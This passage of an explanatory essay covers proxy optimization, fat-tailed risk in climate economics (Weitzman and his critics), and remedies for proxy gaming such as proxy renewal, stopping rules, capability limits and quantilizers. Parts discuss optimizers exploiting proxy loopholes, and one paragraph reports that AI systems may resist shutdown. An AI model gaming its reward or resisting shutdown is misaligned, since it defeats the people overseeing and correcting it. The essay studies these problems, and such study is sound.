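The problem is easier when the uncertainty is about facts. If we are unsure whether a wetland protects a town from floods, the hypotheses concern the same people's safety, and we can use their attitudes to risk to set a common scale. If we are instead unsure whether the wetland matters for its own sake, the hypotheses have no such outcome in common.

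### When uncertainty favours an extreme

An agent that is unsure of its objective sometimes does best by committing to the likelier one instead of compromising. Suppose a robot can stand on a left square, a right square or a worthless square between them. It assigns a 50.1 percent chance to each turn on the left being worth 1 and turns on the right being worth nothing, and a 49.9 percent chance to the reverse. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever, because alternating would waste turns in the middle.

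Before learning the probabilities, someone who cared only about the right square could have agreed to a policy of always pursuing the likelier square, even though the policy seems unfair to them. If each square had an equal chance of being the likelier one, this policy gives that person a better expected result than alternating.

The result depends on linear returns. Suppose instead that after n turns on the correct square, the next turn there is worth only 1/(ln n + 1). The robot should then keep returning to both squares, because the value of staying on either one eventually falls below the value of moving. The same contrast appears when dividing 100 units of a resource between x and y, if there is a 51 percent chance that only x matters and a 49 percent chance that only y does. All 100 units should go to x if utility is linear, but the best split is 51 for x and 49 for y if it is logarithmic.

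The switch to the right square can again come very late. If the robot is 90 percent sure of the left square, it should spend about 3,000 turns there before the right square offers more expected reward per turn. If it is 99 percent sure, it should spend about 4 × 10⁴² turns there first.

Linear returns don't always favor an extreme choice either. Suppose the robot in the first example can also use a square that is worth 0.7 if the first hypothesis is right and 0.5 if the second is. There it expects a reward of 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 on the left square, so it should choose the compromise. In the running example, the fixed budget allows no intermediate option this good, so only the shape of the utility function can give a reason to spread resources.

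This assumes that the true objective is among the candidates and has a reasonable probability. A learning method that penalizes complicated objectives could give too little weight to the true one, and diminishing returns can't fully compensate for that.

The candidates must also reflect what people know about their proxies. Armstrong considers an agent that knows its proxy and thinks each possible error in it is exactly as likely as the opposite error. The errors cancel in expectation, so the agent maximizes the proxy. But people usually know more than this. In his example of a nail factory, the proxy counts straight pieces of metal and the true objective counts nails. The opposite error would make the true objective twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. An agent that knows maximizing the proxy does harm can rule out many such candidates, and will no longer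 simply maximize it. A commenter objects that knowing this may not help much, since the agent could find another policy that exploits the proxy in a different way.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) finds a similar problem in climate economics. He asks how much people should give up now for one extra, certain unit of consumption in the distant future. The answer is proportional to expected marginal utility in the future, and an extra unit is worth most if people turn out to be desperately poor.

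1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of present consumption, and let Y = ln C. Suppose people know that Y follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with a known average, but have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations.
2. Averaging over the possible spreads gives Y a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Here it falls only as a power of their size.
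3. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion η, marginal utility is C^(−η), or e^(−ηY). It grows exponentially as Y falls.
4. Exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

For example, suppose η is 2 and the probability density falls with the tenth power of Y. Between Y = −50 and Y = −100, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000 while marginal utility grows by a factor of about 10⁴³. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to offset the growth in marginal utility.

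Weitzman avoids the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some positive level. His "dismal theorem" is that the price people should pay for the extra unit grows without limit as that level approaches zero. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a floor keeps the result finite, but the result can become arbitrarily large as the floor is lowered.

Nordhaus (2010) summarizes the theorem as giving society an "indefinitely large expected loss", but expected marginal utility can be infinite when expected loss is finite. The theorem holds for any η above zero. With η = ½, for example, people should pay an unlimited price for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption, even though the worst possible loss is finite. With logarithmic utility, where η is 1, utility is unbounded below, but expected utility is the average of Y, which is finite. In Weitzman's example, expected utility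 falls to minus infinity only when η is above 1.

Weitzman sets the lower limit on consumption using a number λ, which measures how much consumption people would trade for a lower risk of catastrophe. He values one person's life at roughly 100 times yearly consumption, and supposes that the figure for civilization is much higher. If η is 2 and there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, his formula implies that people should give up 33 percent of consumption to prevent it when λ is 100, 83 percent when λ is 1,000, and 98 percent when λ is 10,000.

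Weitzman's main answer to anyone who would remove the infinity by setting a limit is that the finite result depends heavily on a number nobody knows how to choose. He also rejects treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero, but he doesn't think every imaginable disaster deserves the same concern. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to put a fairly firm, very low probability on a large impact, whereas nobody has observed the climate's response to such a rapid release of greenhouse gases.

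### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concludes that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. The theorem requires both a fat enough tail and marginal utility that rises without limit.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, disputes the second requirement. He sees no reason for marginal utility to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Zero consumption usually means death, so he expects marginal utility to become very large, perhaps as large as the value of a life or many times that, but still finite.

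He illustrates the effect of a cap with a simple model in which warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. With η = 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5 degrees of warming. The next table, calculated from his formulas, shows expected marginal utility when marginal utility stops rising at a given temperature.

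| Temperature at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

With a cap at 5 degrees, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for preventing warming, because it makes moderately high temperatures more likely. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat isn't enough. But the last column also supports Weitzman, since moving the cap from 5 to 20 degrees more than doubles the result, so even though the cap keeps the result finite, we still need to judge how bad the worst outcomes are.

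Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version.

### Utility functions that keep expectations finite

Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, work out which utility functions avoid infinite results under any probability distribution. Expected utility is finite for every distribution only if utility is bounded. For Weitzman's price to stay finite, they require a condition on risk aversion near zero consumption. Under their usual assumptions, this means marginal utility must be finite at zero, so the Inada condition must fail.

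Functions with constant relative risk aversion don't meet this requirement. The exponential function 1 − e^(−βx) does, and so does the function that the same researchers recommend in *Pareto utility* (2013),

U(x) = 1 − (a/(x + a))ᵏ,

where a and k are positive constants. With the values they choose for a climate model, an extra unit of consumption at zero is worth about 56 times as much as one at roughly today's level. Losing all consumption lowers utility from 0.91 to 0.

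Ikefuji and colleagues then replace the normal distribution of economic shocks in the model with a fat-tailed one. The probability that half the world's people end up in extreme poverty rises 43,000-fold, to about 2 in 100,000, but the recommended cut in emissions stays at 9.1 percent. They count this stability as an advantage. That is reasonable if their utility function assigns the right loss to extreme poverty, because a rare event with a modest loss has little effect on an average.

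However, their results can't show that the function is right. They assume that nobody would spend everything to reduce a catastrophic risk, and choose functions that fit this assumption. This is a sensible test of consistency, but many functions pass it, and they can imply different answers about how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary loss.

### Uncertain substitutes for nature

In the two-hypothesis example, the best allocation depends only on the average weight on ln y, so uncertainty itself has no effect. Someone certain that true utility is 0.95 ln x + 0.05 ln y would keep 5 units of y, just like someone who gives y a 10 percent chance of being essential.

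Uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution, σ, has a different effect, since it can raise the expected value of a service. Gollier (2018), in *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability*, considers an ecosystem service whose supply stays constant while the economy grows. If consumption grows tenfold over a century and 1/σ is 1, the value of the service also grows tenfold. Suppose instead that 1/σ is equally likely to be 0, which means other goods replace the service perfectly, or 2. The value then either stays the same or becomes 100 times larger. The expected value is about 50 times the original, five times what it would be if 1/σ were known to be 1.

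Economic growth is also uncertain, and a service that becomes most valuable when people are rich is poor insurance against hard times, which lowers its present value. Gollier proves that, in his model, the first effect always outweighs this one, so greater uncertainty about 1/σ with the same average raises the value of natural capital.

Gollier assumes that 1/σ is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that there is a small yearly chance of economic disaster. Under these assumptions, a marginal increase in a service delivered 64 or more years from now has infinite value. The annual discount rate, which converts future services into present ones, stays near 1.6 percent for horizons up to about 40 years, then falls to −8.7 percent at 45 years and −183 percent at 50.

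The value is infinite because the normal distribution gives some probability to every value of 1/σ, however large. It also gives about a 2 percent probability to negative values, which make no sense for an elasticity of substitution. In the simpler model without disasters, limiting 1/σ to a finite range keeps the discount rate finite at every horizon. As with the dismal theorem, the infinite value depends on beliefs about extremes that no data can check, but the finding that uncertainty raises the value of nature holds without them.

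### Whether tiny probabilities should dominate

A small chance of unlimited loss doesn't have to dominate a decision if people can protect themselves in small amounts. The formula y = 50p gives only 0.00005 units of y to keep when p is one in a million. The amount is never zero, but what people give up to keep it shrinks along with the probability.

The same is true if many omitted goods might be essential. Suppose there are twelve, each has a 5 percent chance of being the one that matters as much as x, and there is a 40 percent chance that only x matters. The best allocation keeps 2.5 units of each omitted good and leaves 70 for x. If at most one good can be essential, the omitted goods never get more than 50 units in total, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Pindyck makes a similar point about catastrophes. If people would pay 10 percent of GDP to prevent any one of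 twelve disasters, they can't pay 120 percent to prevent them all, so they have to compare the risks.

The decision is harder when y can be protected only in large amounts. Suppose y is an animal population that dies out below 30 units, so the choice is between (70, 30) and (100, 0). Maximizing expected logarithmic utility then means keeping the 30 units even if the chance that y is essential is one in a trillion. If y turns out not to matter, keeping them wastes 30 percent of the budget.

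If every available plan leaves even a tiny chance that y will accidentally fall to zero, then every plan has an expected utility of minus infinity. Expected utility then gives no reason to prefer a careful plan to a reckless one, even though the utility function was meant to express extreme concern for y.

Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would avoid both results, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and a risk could end up ignored just because it was divided into many smaller ones. It seems better to put a finite value on the complete loss of y and check how much the decision depends on it. Suppose that, if y is essential, choosing (100, 0) over (70, 30) is as bad as cutting both attributes to a thousandth of their amounts, which lowers utility by 6.9. Keeping the 30 units is then worthwhile if p is above 4.9 percent. If the loss is as bad as cutting both to a millionth, the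 threshold is 2.5 percent. On either estimate, keeping y is worthwhile if p is 20 percent but not if it is one in a trillion.

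## Changing the objective or the optimizer

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can change the world only through the optimizer, so they can't set aside a few units of y themselves as a hedge. They have to change what the optimizer maximizes or how it works. To prevent unlimited loss, a remedy has to remove at least one assumption of Theorem 2. Capping the proxy, for example, removes the assumption that the proxy always increases. Adding the missing attributes removes the assumption that the proxy is incomplete, although Cross and colleagues show that optimizing a proxy with every attribute can still do harm if its trade-offs are wrong.

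For their remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the compactness condition and also assume that U is concave and C is convex. Convexity means that the value of C at a weighted average of two states is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those states.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

The simplest remedy is to forbid the optimizer from changing any omitted attribute. The optimizer can then no longer free resources by lowering y, which is the exchange behind Theorem 1. The proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes set to their current values. By Proposition 2, the two are then equal at every state the optimizer can reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

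The gains may be small. At (20, 80) in the running example, all 100 units are in use, so x can't rise while y stays at 80. But from (20, 50), with 30 units unused, the optimizer can raise x to 50, which increases true utility from 3.45 to the optimum of 3.91.

To use this remedy, people must either list the omitted attributes or find a way to protect attributes they haven't listed. Researchers working on *impact minimization* try to do the latter by restricting changes to the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. A broad restriction may also block changes that people want. Leaving an attribute alone may not be enough to protect it. For example, a building decays without maintenance even if the optimizer never touches it.

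### Renewing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other approach drops the assumption that the optimizer uses one proxy forever. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and then keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the optimizer off.

Regular checks guarantee nothing if the optimizer can be wasteful. At (20, 80), it could raise x by 0.01 and cut y to a floor of 1. The proxy would improve, but true utility would fall from 3.69 to 1.50. Since this could happen before the first check, the best result people can guarantee is no change, which they get by switching the optimizer off immediately (Proposition 3).

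Optimizing an incomplete proxy is more promising if the optimizer lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. By Theorem 3, the proxy should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, because each unit of resource moved into them adds more utility than it takes away. Sensitivities change gradually with the state, so this stays true for small enough moves.

Proposition 4 covers a sequence of such moves. If the optimizer is too slow to leave the safe region between checks, true utility rises in every round.

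Suppose true utility is ln x + ln y + ln z, there are 100 units to divide among x, y and z, and the proxy can include at most two of these attributes. The world starts at (10, 30, 60), where true utility is 9.80. One round works as follows.

1. People measure the sensitivities, which are 0.100 for x, 0.033 for y and 0.017 for z. They include the top two, so the proxy is ln x + ln y.
2. The optimizer takes resources from z. The worst case is that it gives them all to y, where they add less than they would to x. Even this raises true utility until y and z are both 45, which takes 15 units.
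3. If the optimizer moves at most 2 units a week, a check after five weeks comes in time. In the worst case the state is then (10, 40, 50), with a true utility of 9.90. If x had received the 10 units instead, true utility would be 10.31.
4. People measure again. In the worst case, the sensitivities are now 0.100, 0.025 and 0.020. The old proxy would be safe for only 5 more units, so people drop y and use ln x alone, which is safe for 15.

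The next table continues with the worst case in each round.

| Round | State at the start | Proxy | Worst state after 10 units move | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 30, 60) | ln x + ln y | (10, 40, 50) | 9.90 |
| 2 | (10, 40, 50) | ln x | (20, 30, 50) | 10.31 |
| 3 | (20, 30, 50) | ln x + ln y | (20, 40, 40) | 10.37 |
| 4 | (20, 40, 40) | ln x | (30, 30, 40) | 10.49 |

The maximum true utility is 10.52. If people had never replaced the first proxy and z could not fall below 1, the optimizer would have ended at (49.5, 49.5, 1), where true utility is 7.80.

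A fifth round of 10 units might achieve nothing, since it could lead to (30, 40, 30), which is as good as (30, 30, 40). People have to check more often as the sensitivities get closer together. They can also stop making progress well below the optimum if the proxy can include too few attributes. If it can include only one, the optimizer might raise x entirely at the expense of y and reach (20, 20, 60), where true utility is 10.09. The top two sensitivities are then equal, and no single-attribute proxy guarantees a further gain.

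### Pairing the most and least sensitive attributes

Proposition 5 avoids this problem by combining renewal with fixed attributes. In each round, the proxy includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the optimizer must leave the rest unchanged. From (10, 30, 60), it first trades z for x and stops at (35, 30, 35). Then y is the most sensitive, and trading x for y gives (32.5, 32.5, 35), where true utility is within 0.002 of the optimum. The proxy stops rising when true utility does, so nobody has to interrupt the optimizer at the right moment.

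Repeating this raises true utility in each round and converges to a state where all sensitivities are equal and no resources are left over. If U is concave and C is convex, that state is optimal. Concavity is essential because with U = x² + y², the sensitivities are also equal at (50, 50), which is the worst split.

### What the remedies require people to measure

Neth objects that these methods assume away the original problem, which is that people use a proxy because they can't measure everything that matters. The methods require people to be able to measure every attribute, since any of them might need to enter the proxy at some point. Working out sensitivities also requires measuring true utility. In the worked example, the proxy never included more than two attributes, yet people needed to know all three at every check.

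One possible answer is that some attributes are too expensive to measure constantly but can be measured occasionally. For example, a platform could survey its users' well-being once a year even if it can't measure well-being after every recommendation. The renewal method also needs only a rough ranking of sensitivities, as long as they are far apart. This answer doesn't work for attributes that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure.

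Neth also points out that Proposition 5 relies on compactness, which excludes utility functions with a lower bound. This seems less serious, because fixed floors usually ensure that a best feasible state exists anyway.

Requiring good results on several proxies at once helps only if some of them cover the missing attribute. Neth also considers abandoning explicit objectives and requiring only that an agent's preferences be consistent, for example that it prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. According to standard theorems, such an agent behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. But that function could be the harmful proxy, so requiring consistency removes none of the assumptions behind unlimited loss.

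### Stopping when things get worse

Neth prefers a weaker rule called "chill optimization". People start with the best proxy they can devise, stop the optimizer when true utility begins to fall, and then look for a better proxy. The rule removes the assumption that the optimizer continues until the proxy reaches its maximum. People only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, so they don't have to measure true utility or any sensitivity. But the rule may never reach the optimum, and people may end slightly worse off than they started if true utility falls from the first step.

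If an optimizer moves fast, true utility can fall below its starting value between one check and the next. Suppose the optimizer starts at (20, 80) in the running example and moves 40 units between checks, and y cannot fall below 1. At the first check the world is at (60, 40) and true utility has risen from 3.69 to 3.89, so people let the optimizer continue. By the second check the world has reached (99, 1), and true utility has fallen to 2.30.

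Neth notes that delayed effects and unobservable attributes can hide a decline. Even if people notice a change, they may not know what caused it. The next table shows a step in the running example where the optimizer moves one unit from y to x while an outside event changes y by two units.

| State before | Outside event | Effect of the optimizer alone | Change people observe | Result of the stopping rule |
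|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 70) | y loses 2 units | +0.009 | −0.006 | They stop a helpful optimizer |
| (60, 40) | y gains 2 units | −0.004 | +0.021 | They let a harmful optimizer continue |

To avoid both mistakes, people would need to estimate what would have happened without the optimizer.

The rule also assumes that people can stop the optimization. In public policy, laws or institutions may keep a failing target in force. An AI system may resist being switched off because stopping usually gives it a lower proxy score than continuing. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers this problem easier to solve than constructing the best proxy for every state, which seems right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's renewal method also works only if the optimizer lets people replace its proxy.

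### Limiting capability

Marklund and colleagues study a different way to avoid the extreme end point, which is to make the optimizer less capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where true rewards lie between −1 and 1, they prove that a highly capable agent performs catastrophically, meaning below their safety threshold, unless its proxy contains enough information about the true reward. Their theorem has demanding conditions:

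- The proxy depends only on outcomes, and the designers fix it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment completely and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- Knowing which outcomes the agent could bring about reveals nothing about which ones people would like.

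Under these conditions, the number of bits of information the proxy needs is at least

D/p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the value of an arbitrary outcome. The formula divides by p because a proxy that identifies only one safe outcome is of little use if that outcome is probably unattainable, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p of them.

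Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on D as well as p. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary outcome counts as 0.01 in the formula, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. The theorem doesn't rule out safety with that much information, though more might be needed. Marklund and colleagues expect a far higher minimum. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach one terabyte only if the 0.01 were instead about 2 to the power of −16 trillion.

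The independence of rewards is probably the least realistic condition. Someone who dislikes blackouts dislikes them in many outcomes that differ in other ways, so the rewards of those outcomes are not independent. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but it still requires independence between groups. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so p might stay small. But if a group is broad, such as all outcomes without a blackout, a capable agent can almost certainly reach at least one of them. Then p is close to 1, and the contingency plan adds almost nothing to the minimum.

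Their "Goldilocks' Law" concerns an agent with limited capability. The agent maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from a base distribution).

The base distribution gives equal probability to all the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. The number λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent picks one of these policies at random, and as λ grows it increasingly favours those with high proxy rewards.

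Suppose that of 1,000 such policies, 700 are ordinary, 299 are improvements, and one exploits a loophole in the proxy. Each ordinary policy has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0, each improvement has a true reward of 0.7 and a proxy reward of 0.5, and the exploit has a true reward of −0.9 and a proxy reward of 1.

| Optimization pressure λ | Chance of the loophole | Expected true reward |
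|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 99% | −0.88 |

A little optimization pressure helps because it mostly shifts probability from ordinary policies to better ones. With more pressure, the loophole's higher proxy reward outweighs its rarity.

Goldilocks' Law states that, however few bits of information designers can provide, some proxy and some positive λ raise the expected true reward above its starting point. The only substantive condition is that, with positive probability, some base policies are truly better than others. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. Increasing λ slightly from zero with this proxy always raises the expected true reward.

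The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, which is much weaker than a guarantee that limited capability makes a given proxy safe. Designers may have a different proxy whose errors are not random noise. The theorem also doesn't identify the right λ. It proves only that the right limit leads to a better outcome than the starting point, and the gain could be tiny, although Marklund and colleagues claim that the right limit "yields valuable outcomes".

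Developers limit optimization by stopping training early or penalizing departures from a base policy. Marklund and colleagues warn that such limits also reduce the good an AI system can do. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, rather than fixing the proxy in advance. This resembles renewing the proxy, except that the agent can also ask people about outcomes it is unsure of.

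### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another limited optimizer, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with the example of an agent that maximizes its stock-market winnings even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people normally take. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps a top share q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by base probability. This removes the assumption that the optimizer maximizes the proxy.

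No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base distribution's expected harm is h, the quantilizer's is therefore at most h/q. The bound is useful even when utility has no lower limit, provided h is finite and small. With the same 1,000 policies, the results are:

| Share kept | Chance of the loophole | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.69 |
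| 10% | 1% | 0.68 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −0.90 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is probably safe even though nobody has checked it. But the paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. The protection also weakens over repeated choices. If an agent makes ten choices with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution.

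Optimizing less strongly also makes an agent less likely to choose the best policies. If one policy in 1,000 were brilliant instead of harmful, a quantilizer that kept the top 10 percent would choose it only 1 percent of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning, and that the safety benefit is unlikely to justify the lost performance.

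The same work describes a narrower limit, *myopic training*, which ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, so training gives an agent no incentive to develop elaborate plans that pay off only later. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback on whether people approve of each step, prevented language-model agents from exploiting their rewards through multi-step plans. But a short horizon would not protect y in the running example, because each unit taken from y raises x immediately.
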